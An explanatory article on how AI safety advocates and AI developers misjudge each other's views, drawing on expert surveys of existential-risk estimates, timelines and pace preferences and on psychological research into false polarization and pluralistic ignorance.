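# Misperception between AI safety advocates and AI developers

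## The two groups and the claim that they disagree less than they think

AI safety advocates work on, or argue for, reducing severe risks from advanced AI. AI developers do research or engineering that makes AI systems more capable, at universities or companies. For more than a decade, members of the two groups have argued in public about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, how soon it might happen and what to do about it. Each group gets much of its knowledge of the other second-hand, through news reports, short public statements and rumour. Some observers have concluded that the two groups disagree less than they think.

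The gravest danger in dispute is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. People often summarize their view of it as a "p(doom)", an informal term for a person's estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI. Definitions and time limits vary, so two people who give a p(doom) may be estimating the probability of different outcomes. Even so, the estimates differ widely. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whose estimate is 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who thinks the probability is effectively zero.

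### Where the groups overlap

The two labels describe what people do, and one person can do both. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ safety researchers of their own. When lab employees published a joint statement on the pace of AI development in July 2026, the signatories included Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. (Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers intend.)

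Pachocki, whose job is to make models more capable, is also worried. He wrote in 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Karanam doubts that most researchers share such fears, but acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that many of the "doomers" in the headlines research and build these systems day to day.

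The same person can also be both hopeful and worried about AI. The best-known evidence comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 among researchers who had published at leading AI venues. It asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in the 2023 round, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of those optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Dividing people into worried and unworried therefore produces different groups from dividing them into advocates and developers.

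### Three populations behind the word "expert"

A good deal of confusion comes from treating three populations as one.

Academic machine-learning authors are by far the largest group, and most surveys of "AI researchers" sample them. For the 2023 ESPAI, AI Impacts wrote to every author it could contact from six publication venues, about 20,000 people, some of whom work in companies. Few of the respondents are safety specialists. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that only 10.3% said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and she treats that figure as a rough upper limit on the safety community's share. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 people from the wider research population.

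Frontier-lab staff are far fewer and much harder to reach. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25. Seven worked at a frontier company, which the paper defines as xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, and four had left one. Every participant at a frontier company described regular internal discussion of AI systems that improve AI. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth, and one doctoral student said that a person who raises the subject in a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Because the sample is small and ten participants came through recommendations and professional contacts, the interviews give a rough picture of the two working cultures but can't support percentages.

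The other group is the safety community outside the labs, which consists of people in nonprofits and think tanks and some academics and independent writers. They often share the fears of lab staff but reject their conclusions. Zvi Mowshowitz, an independent writer on AI, argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that even the best practice Anthropic hopes to spread through the industry is "woefully inadequate".

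The word "expert" can cover any of these people. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, accepted anyone with two years in a relevant role at an AI research lab, a safety organisation, a government AI agency, a think tank or a university. About two-thirds of the 111 experts in Field's survey were academics, and only ten or so were safety researchers. An average of their answers mostly reflects academic opinion. Even if the survey was careful, a newspaper that reports that average as the view of "the people building AI" misinforms its readers.

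### Beliefs, and beliefs about beliefs

A first-order belief is what a person thinks about a question, such as an office worker's view that the Monday meeting is a waste of time. A second-order belief is what a person thinks other people believe about that question, such as the same worker's assumption that everybody else finds the meeting useful. The worker may be wrong about what colleagues think even if the meeting is a waste of time.

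False disagreement is the part of a perceived disagreement that disappears when each side learns the other's actual views. Suppose one flatmate wants the heating at 19 degrees and thinks the other wants 24, but the other actually wants 20. The perceived gap is five degrees and the real gap is one, so the other four are false disagreement. Usually, as in this example, some real disagreement remains.

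False polarization is the tendency to see two groups' views as further apart than they are. For example, cyclists might think drivers want to get rid of every cycle lane, and drivers might think cyclists want to get rid of every car, even though most people in both groups would accept a wider road.

Pluralistic ignorance is a state in which most members of a group misjudge what most of their own group believes. The psychologist Dale Miller gives a familiar example in *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023). Students confused by a lecture don't raise their hands, and each takes the others' silence as a sign that they understood.

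Miller separates pluralistic ignorance from the false consensus effect, the habit of assuming that other people are more like oneself than they are. False consensus is a correlation between people's own views and their guesses about others' views, while pluralistic ignorance is a gap between the group's average guess and the truth. For example, at a company where 60% of engineers want stricter testing, those in favour might guess on average that 40% of their colleagues agree, while those against guess 15%. Those in favour guess higher than those against, which is false consensus. The average guess across all the engineers is 30%, half the true figure, which is pluralistic ignorance. Researchers can detect either effect only if they ask people to estimate others' opinions as well as give their own.

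Two groups can also seem further apart than they are when people misjudge their own side. Miller describes studies of prisons in which both guards and inmates thought their peers were less sympathetic to the other side than they themselves were. The guards and inmates with the most hardline views were more visible because they tended to appoint themselves spokesmen. If the most vocal developers and safety advocates are also the least typical, members of both groups will misjudge their own colleagues as well as their opponents.

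### Disagreements that are real

People would still disagree about plenty even if they understood one another's views perfectly. Some of these disagreements are factual, such as whether operators will always be able to switch off an AI system that behaves badly. In Field's survey, participants who wanted artificial general intelligence built soon tended to say yes, and those who wanted it never built tended to say no. This question may be a crux for some of them, meaning that its answer would change their minds about the larger dispute, but a correlation can't show that it is.

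People can also disagree because their values differ. Two people who both put the chance of catastrophe at 5% may disagree about whether cures for disease would justify that risk. People who share both their fears and their values can still disagree about policy. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) describes a 2025 debate in which the safety commentator Liron Shapira accepted that Anthropic's employees are sincerely concerned about alignment. He objected that by building AI anyway, the company makes it acceptable for anybody to build it. Learning more about what the employees believe would not remove that objection, because Shapira already understands their belief correctly.

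*Why They Disagree* (2025) analyses opinions about AI risk and sorts the premises of opposing arguments by type. Of the premises at the root of disagreements over existential risk, about 40% were beliefs about what causes what, about 26% were forecasts, 11% were value judgements and 4% were definitions. By that count the dispute is mainly factual, so evidence could in principle reduce it.

An imagined disagreement differs from these other kinds because it rests on a wrong second-order belief, which is a belief about what someone else believes. If a safety advocate thinks a developer sees no danger, but the developer puts the chance of disaster at 5%, part of their dispute is imaginary, whatever they conclude about facts, values or policy.

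### Scott Alexander's essay of 2015

*AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a 2015 post by Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex, is the classic statement of the claim that the two sides disagree less than they think. Alexander was responding to a run of articles in Popular Science, Fusion and the blog Marginal Revolution that contrasted worried celebrities, such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, with unworried experts. He complained that their writers kept quoting the same few researchers, including LeCun and Andrew Ng, and never asked whether others in the field thought differently.

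So he drew up a counter-list of prestigious AI and machine learning researchers who had made several strong statements about a near-term "singularity" (runaway growth in machine intelligence), extreme risk from superintelligent AI, or both. To count as prestigious, a researcher had to be a full professor with highly cited papers or a respected industry scientist. He found ten contemporaries and added two dead pioneers, Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, expected control and safety to become as central to AI as containment is to nuclear fusion research. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, predicted that machines would pass human level in the mid-2020s and that the risks would start to matter in practice after that.

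Alexander did not think the field was split into two warring camps, and he worried that readers would take his list as evidence that it was. As he read them, the sceptics kept making two points: that nobody was near human-level AI or could see an obvious path to it, and that anyone who demanded a ban on AI research was an idiot. He agreed with both points and said that the leaders of the AI risk movement did too.

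On timing, he cited a 2014 survey in which AI researchers gave, on average, a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had made the risk famous, had said he expected human-level AI significantly later than that. Fear of AI therefore did not seem to depend on thinking it was close.

Alexander looked for fuller statements on policy from the two best-known sceptics. LeCun had said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, people still needed to think about it and design precautions. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft had said that the stakes justified some time and effort even if the chance was small. Alexander then summarised the positions of the sceptics and the believers, giving both the same two recommendations in opposite order. Each side would put a couple of bright people to work on the preliminaries,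 and neither would panic or ban research. He inferred from this that there was little real controversy between them.

However, he added that serious differences remained over how quickly to act, and that these depended mostly on whether AI might improve so abruptly (a "hard takeoff") that only preparations made in advance would matter. He also saw little sign that most AI researchers with opinions on the subject understood that possibility.

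### How far the argument reaches

The list refutes the claim that no real AI researcher worries, since a few counterexamples are enough to do that. It doesn't show how common the worry was, because Alexander chose people who had made strong statements, and he could have compiled much the same list whether 2% or 60% of the field agreed with them. The people on the list also differ more than they appear to. The roboticist Hans Moravec qualified by predicting that machines would surpass humans, but he welcomed them as humanity's heirs, so his values differ deeply from those of anyone who considers that outcome a catastrophe.

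Alexander has even less evidence for the sceptics' side of the comparison, where he relies on LeCun and Horvitz. The essay includes no recommendation from Ng, although Alexander named him as someone who regularly appears in these articles. LeCun's statement also ends with "we have quite a bit of time", which is close to the point on which Alexander admitted that the sides differed.

A larger weakness is the inference from shared recommendations to shared views. A precaution is worth taking when it costs less than the probability of disaster multiplied by the harm and by the fraction of the risk that the precaution removes. The policy everyone agreed on in 2015 cost a few salaries. Given the possible loss of humanity's future, that cost looks reasonable whether a person puts the risk at 1% or 50%. Horvitz reasons this way. Agreement on such a cheap measure is weak evidence that people hold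 similar beliefs, and it does little to show what they would do if caution became expensive. One of the first commenters on the essay already wanted "more than a few smart people" on the problem.

Two days later Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, presented the essay on the website of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation. She reduced it to the message that AI researchers agree that hype is bad and research into risks is good, and she left out the paragraph about serious differences. The public quarrel also continued. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni later wrote that experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity, and *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* was published in reply.

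In 2026 the policy debate is about how fast AI development should go. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, delayed a training run in November and wants the industry to slow down, but even he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" (Associated Press, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The agreement Alexander found does not settle this debate, because two people who agreed in 2015 that a few researchers should start work on the problem can now disagree about whether a company should train its next model at all.

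## What AI researchers and safety advocates report believing

Scott Alexander's list showed that some prestigious researchers worried about AI, but not how many. Learning that requires surveying many researchers without choosing them for their opinions, which AI Impacts has done four times. Nobody has surveyed safety advocates on that scale, but 59 of their leaders answered a similar question about existential risk in February 2026, which allows a rough comparison.

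### What researchers told AI Impacts

AI Impacts published its 2024 round as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the team emailed 19,874 addresses in December 2024, all of people who had published the year before at one of five leading AI conferences or in one journal. It received 2,052 responses, about 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The results came out in September 2026, so they describe opinion from before two years of very fast AI progress.

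AI Impacts warns that the sample doesn't represent the whole industry. Frontier labs publish less and less at the venues the survey draws on, so their researchers are probably underrepresented. Other evidence about lab staff is thin. The nonprofit Palisade Research filmed interviews with 22 current and former lab employees and had released 12 when SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* described the series. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at roughly one in two. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, and called that absurdly high. But Palisade found people through its own contacts, and a disproportionate number came from safety teams. The interviews show that such views exist inside the labs, but they are weak evidence of how common those views are.

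In the survey's most quoted question, researchers estimate how likely it is that progress in AI will one day wipe out humanity or disempower it in a "similarly permanent and severe" way. The median answer in 2024 was 10%, and a minority of very high answers pulled the mean up to 18.3%. AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent one of three versions of this question. The first has no further conditions, the second counts only disasters caused by humans' inability to control AI, and the third counts only the next 100 years. Of the 1,489 researchers who answered one of the three versions, 51% put the risk at 10% or more and 26% put it at 25% or more.

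These are guesses about something that has never happened, and it's unclear how much of the probability refers to literal extinction. Katja Grace says in the AI Impacts FAQ that the share may be low, since some respondents wrote in other kinds of disaster and researchers often seem more concerned about those.

More researchers worry about what people will do with AI than about AI having the wrong goals. When AI Impacts asked researchers about the next thirty years, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% thought so about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Around 70% had that level of concern about dangerous groups getting powerful tools such as engineered viruses, authoritarian rulers controlling their populations, and growing inequality. For a powerful AI having the wrong goals or causing a catastrophe, the shares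 were 46% and 43% respectively. Those shares are still large, but when O'Donovan and colleagues asked an open-ended question, only 3% named existential risk as their main worry.

### How the answers have changed since 2016

AI Impacts combines survey answers into a year by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that outperform people, has a 50% chance of existing. That year was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 between 2016 and 2024.

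Estimates of the danger have been steadier. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in the 2016 survey round, the median researcher gave a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, and a 20% chance to an extremely good one. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that the median for extremely bad outcomes was still 5% six years later. It also mentions that Zhang and colleagues had found a median of 2% with a similar question.

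Researchers' median estimate of the risk doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. The mean rose by only about two percentage points, from the 16.2% that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) records for the same question in 2023. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, a median can stay at 5% for years and then jump to 10% when a small share of respondents change their answers.

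In the 2023 round, many optimists still saw a real chance of disaster, and 59% of those who expected a bad outcome on balance gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. AI Impacts concluded that few researchers were confident of either a good or a bad outcome.

### The nine in ten who didn't answer

About 90% of the people AI Impacts wrote to in 2024 did not reply. If worried researchers were more likely to reply than unworried ones, a problem known as non-response bias, all of these figures are too high. A critic discussing the 2023 results under the post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* suggested that researchers who did not care about AI risk might never have opened the survey. The critic proposed inviting 4,000 people at random and paying them $100 each. The survey team had already tried paying $100 the year before, and if anything it lowered the response rate.

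Grace sets out several checks in the AI Impacts FAQ, nearly all on the 2023 round, which had a response rate of 15%. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Few people left when the questions about extinction appeared, since 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. Only about 15% of those who looked at the first few pages left without answering anything.

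AI Impacts also looked up demographic details for many of the people who had not replied. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of those invited. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia replied at 84% of the average rate. Their median estimates of the risk were higher than others', so their lower response rate would have made the field look less worried than it is.

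Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as for all respondents. Committed safety advocates are unlikely to describe themselves that way, so enthusiasts for AI safety did not produce the headline figure.

The check can't detect researchers who delete the email because they think the whole subject is silly. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps 10% of non-respondents don't respond because of their opinions, though she thinks the true figure is lower. The 2024 survey included a link for people to explain why they were declining. Only 12 used it, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research.

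If only 25% of all the researchers invited in 2024 would put the risk at 10% or more, response bias must have raised that share to the 51% in the results. That would require about 20% of the worried researchers to have replied but only 6.5% of the others, making worried researchers three times as likely to answer an invitation that didn't mention worry. This is possible, but the difference is much bigger than any that AI Impacts found between demographic groups.

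The exact median is less reliable. Of the 1,489 respondents, 51% answered 10% or higher, so removing about 30 of the most worried would bring the median below 10%. A safer summary is that a typical researcher puts the risk between 5% and 10%, and a large minority puts it much higher.

### What safety leaders reported

The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risk. Before the 2026 meeting, attendees answered a survey about the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, and 59 of them agreed to have their answers published. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range from 5% to 95%. Nine people put the chance at 70% or higher.

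A high median is unsurprising in this group because people who think the risk is negligible seldom make a career of reducing it. Critics of the survey also complained that the organisers had invited people who already shared a particular set of ideas. One guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Critics considered several groups under-represented, including academic machine-learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development. These two groups would probably pull the median in opposite directions.

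Still, 25% is close to what an older survey found. In *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, people working on AI safety at places such as OpenAI, Berkeley and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave medians of 20% and 30% on two risk questions. Other worried audiences give higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median of around 50% among people who came to a public event on AI risk at Harvard, surveyed before it started. The figure therefore depends on which group is quoted, at around 50% for the Harvard audience, 25% for the summit and 10% for the machine-learning authors.

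### How far the two groups overlap

The table sets the summit's answers beside those of the researchers.

| | AI researchers | Safety leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Date | December 2024 | February 2026 |
| Number of answers | 1,489 | 59 |
| Outcome | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, caused by AI | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no cause given |
| Time limit | None in two versions, 100 years in the third | Before 2100 |
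| Median | 10% | 25% |
| Mean | 18% | 34% |

The median safety leader's risk estimate is two and a half times the median researcher's. But 26% of the researchers put the risk at 25% or more, making them at least as worried as the median safety leader. In this sample alone, that is nearly 390 people, over six times the number of leaders who answered.

If one researcher and one safety leader are picked at random from the two surveys, there is a 26% chance that the researcher said 25% or more, and at least a 50% chance that the leader said 25% or less. Multiplying these shows that the researcher is at least as worried as the leader in at least 13% of pairings, or about one in eight. The true share must be higher, because this leaves out pairs in which both answers are on the same side of 25%.

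The leaders' answers also vary widely. The middle half spans 36 percentage points, while the two groups' medians are 15 points apart. A quarter of the leaders gave 14% or less, which would not be an unusual answer among machine-learning authors.

These estimates are approximate, with errors in both directions. The leaders' question did not mention AI, so their answers may include other causes, such as nuclear war, which one respondent did have in mind. That would raise their estimates. Most of the researchers were given no time limit, which would raise theirs. The researchers also answered fourteen months earlier, and some may have become more worried since. The word "disempowerment" also complicates the comparison, since one leader did not apply it to a future in which human preferences still had a major influence, even if today's humans were gone. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich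 objects, in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that the wording of the AI Impacts question promotes the idea of an existential threat.

The figures therefore can't establish that the gap is exactly 15 points, but they do show that researchers also see some danger, though typically less than safety leaders do. Many individual researchers give risk estimates closer to the typical safety leader's than to the typical researcher's.

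### How soon

The groups also differ in degree about timing, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the definition. The median leader in the summit survey gave artificial general intelligence (AGI) a 50% chance of existing by 2033. The survey defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The researchers' date for HLMI was 2042. But when AI Impacts asked other respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation, the date was 2098. AI Impacts does not know why two such similar questions produce answers 56 years apart. The gap between safety leaders and researchers can look like nine years or 65, depending on which question a writer uses.

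The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expects AI to have had an effect by 2040 comparable to that of a "technology of the century", according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The experts expect faster progress than the public does. For example, they thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median forecast was 10%. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of the panel's forecasts.

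The same median expert expects considerably less progress than the heads of the frontier labs. Views on speed don't fit the usual picture of two camps, because safety leaders and lab heads both expect a great deal of progress soon, while the wider expert community expects less than either group.

Averages also hide wide disagreement within the panel. In 2025 the experts estimated the chance that AI would, by 2040, solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or higher, and another quarter put it at 30% or lower.

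Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too slow. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. For the most part, only the lab chiefs overestimated it, and only slightly. If researchers have noticed this, they would probably give earlier dates now than they did in December 2024, and the gap between them and the safety leaders may have shrunk.

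### More safety research

Views come closest to agreement on safety research. In 2024, 72% of researchers wanted society to give it more priority than it had. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) puts that share at 47% in the 2016 round and found 68% in a separate 2019 survey of 524 researchers. In 2023 it was about 70%, and DailyAI quotes AI Impacts as saying that the share wanting "much more" had risen sharply since 2016.

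Researchers may be endorsing something fairly modest. The 2019 survey described AI safety as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. A developer can want all of that for ordinary commercial reasons, since customers don't like unreliable products. Researchers can support more of this work without much fear of AI, just as everyone could accept the easy precautions in 2015.

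The safety leaders were less keen than the researchers to put more money into technical research. When asked to choose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% picked technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth out of fourteen. They preferred advocacy, policy and governance, corporate campaigns, and US-China relations. They also leaned slightly towards putting fewer resources into addressing the risk of a misaligned AI taking over, and strongly towards putting more into addressing the risk of people using AI to seize power. These answers don't contradict the researchers' wish for more technical research, because they concern additional spending by a community that already funds a lot of it. But they suggest the two groups would spend a larger safety budget differently.

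### Whether AI will turn out well, and how fast to go

Researchers disagree about whether AI will be good for the world. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of American adults. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found much less optimism, with only 33% of practitioners and 10% of the public viewing AI's long-term impact favourably. In both studies, people who work with AI were more hopeful than the public, but only Pew found that most of them were optimistic.

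Respondents to smaller polls are just as divided. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University said 60% to 80%. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for it very weak, and some thought nobody knew enough to give a number.

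AI researchers are most divided over the pace of development. AI Impacts asked them what global rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. In 2024, 34% chose a faster rate, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. The share choosing "much slower" had grown from 5% to 9%. Only about a third of respondents therefore favored slowing down, and about the same share favored speeding up.

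Opinion may have shifted since 2024. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on an October 2026 Cybernews poll in which nearly 40% of 103 AI researchers wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes what appears to be the same poll and reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping. With only 103 respondents and a different question, the poll can't show how far opinion has moved. Even so, 48.5% of the same researchers expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be fairly or very good, while 29% expected it to be bad.

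A person's view of the risk from AI doesn't determine what they want done about it. In the 2024 AI Impacts results, 51% of researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more, but only 34% preferred slower progress. Even if all of the 34% were also in the first group, about 17% of researchers saw that much risk and did not prefer slower progress.

The answers on safety research imply an even larger group. Since 72% wanted more safety research and 63% preferred the current pace or a faster one, at least 35% of researchers must hold both views. Safety advocates who hear only their view on pace may think these researchers don't care about the danger, while developers who hear only their view on safety may expect them to support a pause.

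## What researchers think other researchers believe

Researchers can measure how badly people misjudge one another's views by comparing their guesses about other people's survey answers with the actual answers. Psychologists have used this method on political opponents since at least the 1990s. A few teams have since tried it on AI researchers and people who work on AI safety, and found some large misperceptions and some surprisingly accurate guesses.

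### Two ways to measure a misperception

When people guess how common an opinion is within one population, a single subtraction gives their mistake:

*second-order error = average guessed share − actual share*

Suppose 70% of the teachers at a school want to ban phones, but their average guess is that 45% do. The second-order error is 45 − 70, or −25 percentage points. A negative error means the opinion is more common than people think.

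With two groups, the quantity of interest is how far apart people imagine them to be:

*false polarization = perceived distance between the groups − actual distance between them*

Suppose teachers rate a phone ban at 70 out of 100 on average and parents rate it at 60, so the actual distance is 10 points. If the teachers think that teachers would say 80 and parents would say 30, the perceived distance is 50 points and the false polarization is the difference, 40 points.

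In this example, the teachers guessed 10 points too high for their own group and 30 points too low for the parents, and these errors add up to the 40 points. If they had guessed 30 points too low for both groups, they would still have got the distance between the groups right. People can therefore make large second-order errors without any false polarization.

### Liberals and conservatives

In *Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal* (1995), Robinson, Keltner and colleagues tested how well American students understood their political opponents. In one of two studies, 23 liberals, 20 conservatives and 16 students from the political middle read a one-page account of the 1986 death of Michael Griffith, a young Black man, in Howard Beach, New York. A car had hit him as he ran from a group of white pursuers.

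The students then rated how true they found various statements about the case, some of which reflected badly on Griffith and others on his pursuers. The researchers turned the ratings into a score from 0 (most hostile to Griffith) to 100 (most hostile to the pursuers). Each student also guessed the average ratings of the liberals and of the conservatives in the study.

| | Liberals' score | Conservatives' score | Distance | False polarization |
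|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual answers | 63 | 54 | 9 | |
| Liberals' guesses | 69 | 32 | 37 | 28 |
| Conservatives' guesses | 73 | 37 | 36 | 27 |
| Neutral students' guesses | 74 | 33 | 41 | 32 |

Everybody thought the two sides were about four times as far apart as they were. The neutral students overestimated the gap the most, so the mistake did not depend on having a side.

The conservatives also misjudged other conservatives, guessing that their own side would score 37 when the true figure was 54. This 17-point error accounts for more of their false polarization than their 10-point error about liberals does. All three groups expected the average conservative to give answers more hostile to Griffith than any of the 20 conservatives actually gave.

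Robinson and colleagues attribute this to naive realism, people's conviction that they see the facts objectively. People with that conviction tend to assume that others, including their allies, fit the facts to their ideology.

The effect didn't appear on every question. In the other study, on abortion, the researchers asked students on both sides what would happen if courts restricted access, including whether more people would use birth control and whether most unwanted babies would find adoptive parents. On these two questions, the actual gap between the sides was slightly larger than either side predicted, so the false polarization was negative, although the difference was small enough to be chance.

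The samples were also small, and all the evidence comes from students. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that some students may have pictured a textbook conservative when asked about the average one. Still, the finding was strong enough to start a line of research, which Sherman, Nelson and Ross (2003) call research on false polarization. They tested the same hypothesis in the debate over affirmative action.

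### Support for climate policy

People can also misjudge a group they belong to. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* (Sparkman, Geiger and Weber, 2022) asked 6,119 American adults what share of the country supported each of four climate policies. It compared their guesses with national polls that the same survey company ran that year with the same policy descriptions.

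Actual support for a carbon tax was 67%, but the average guess was just under 37%, a second-order error of −30 points. Support for wind and solar projects on public land was 80%, and the average guess was 43%, an error of −37 points. Across the four policies, people guessed a little over half the real level of support. Depending on the question, 79% to 88% of respondents guessed too low, and the average guess in every state was too low on every question.

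Americans wrongly believed that supporters were a minority. Support was 67%, but the average guess was well below 50%. People who don't know an answer tend to say something close to 50%, which could have pulled guesses down towards 50% but doesn't explain why the average fell well below it.

False consensus explains only a small part of this. Republicans, who support these policies less, estimated national support 5 to 12 points lower than Democrats did, but Democrats also put it below half.

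Sparkman and colleagues also discuss delay as a possible cause. When opinion has changed recently and the law doesn't yet reflect it, people may go on thinking for years that others hold the old views. AI researchers' opinions have also been changing quickly, so their beliefs about one another's views could be out of date for the same reason.

### What language researchers expected of one another

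*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023) describes the most detailed test of this kind within AI, the NLP Community Metasurvey. It surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The team ran the survey in May and June 2022, about half a year before ChatGPT came out, and based it on earlier surveys in which philosophers guessed one another's views.

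The survey targeted active researchers, defined as anyone with at least two papers in the previous three years at the venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's professional body. Of the 480 people who completed it, 327 met this definition, about 5% of the 6,323 researchers who qualified. Nearly three-quarters worked in academia and 22% in industry. Americans made up 58% of the respondents but only 35% of the association's members, and many respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter.

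Respondents said whether they agreed, weakly agreed, weakly disagreed or disagreed with each statement. They had no neutral option, though they could say that the question was ill-posed or that they knew too little to answer. At the end of each section, they guessed what share of the target population would agree at least weakly with each statement. They chose from five bands (0–20%, 20–40% and so on), and the team counted each guess as the midpoint of its band, so a guess of 40–60% became 50%.

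| Statement (shortened) | Average guess | Actual agreement | Second-order error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will solve practically any important problem in NLP | 47% | 17% | +30 |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 58% | 72% | −14 |
| AGI, with its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 56% | 58% | −2 |
| Recent large-scale models are significant steps towards AGI | 57% | 57% | 0 |
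| Automation could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 57% | 73% | −16 |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war | 37% | 36% | +1 |
| Governments should regulate NLP systems | 35% | 41% | −6 |
| NLP research will have a positive impact in future | 71% | 87% | −16 |

Researchers misjudged each other's views most on scaling, the practice of giving existing methods more computing power and data. 17% of respondents thought scaling would be enough to solve practically any important problem in their field, but the average guess was 47%, an overestimate of 30 percentage points.

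A mistake like that can distort a debate. A sceptic who thinks half the field believes in scaling may hesitate to disagree, and an outside critic may write an article attacking a belief that five out of six researchers don't hold. Michael and colleagues suggest that public excitement about large models at the time did not reflect what most NLP researchers thought.

The guesses about catastrophe, however, were almost perfect. About a third of researchers found a disaster on the scale of nuclear war plausible, and their colleagues expected about a third to. Researchers also knew that the field was divided over AGI. If NLP researchers are typical, AI researchers can be quite wrong about one another's technical views and still estimate fairly well how many of them are worried.

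### How far to trust the guesses

On government regulation, the average guess was only 6 points below the true figure of 41% agreement, but many individual guesses were much further off. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in a longer version of the same paper, report that 31% of respondents put agreement at 0–20%. Others guessed too high, and the errors largely cancelled out in the average.

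The five bands also make small errors hard to interpret. A respondent who knew that 58% of the field considered AGI a priority would have picked the 40–60% band, which counted as 50%, so a correct answer would have been recorded as an error of −8 points. Differences of less than about 10 points therefore mean little in this survey, but the 30-point difference on scaling is far too large to be due to the bands.

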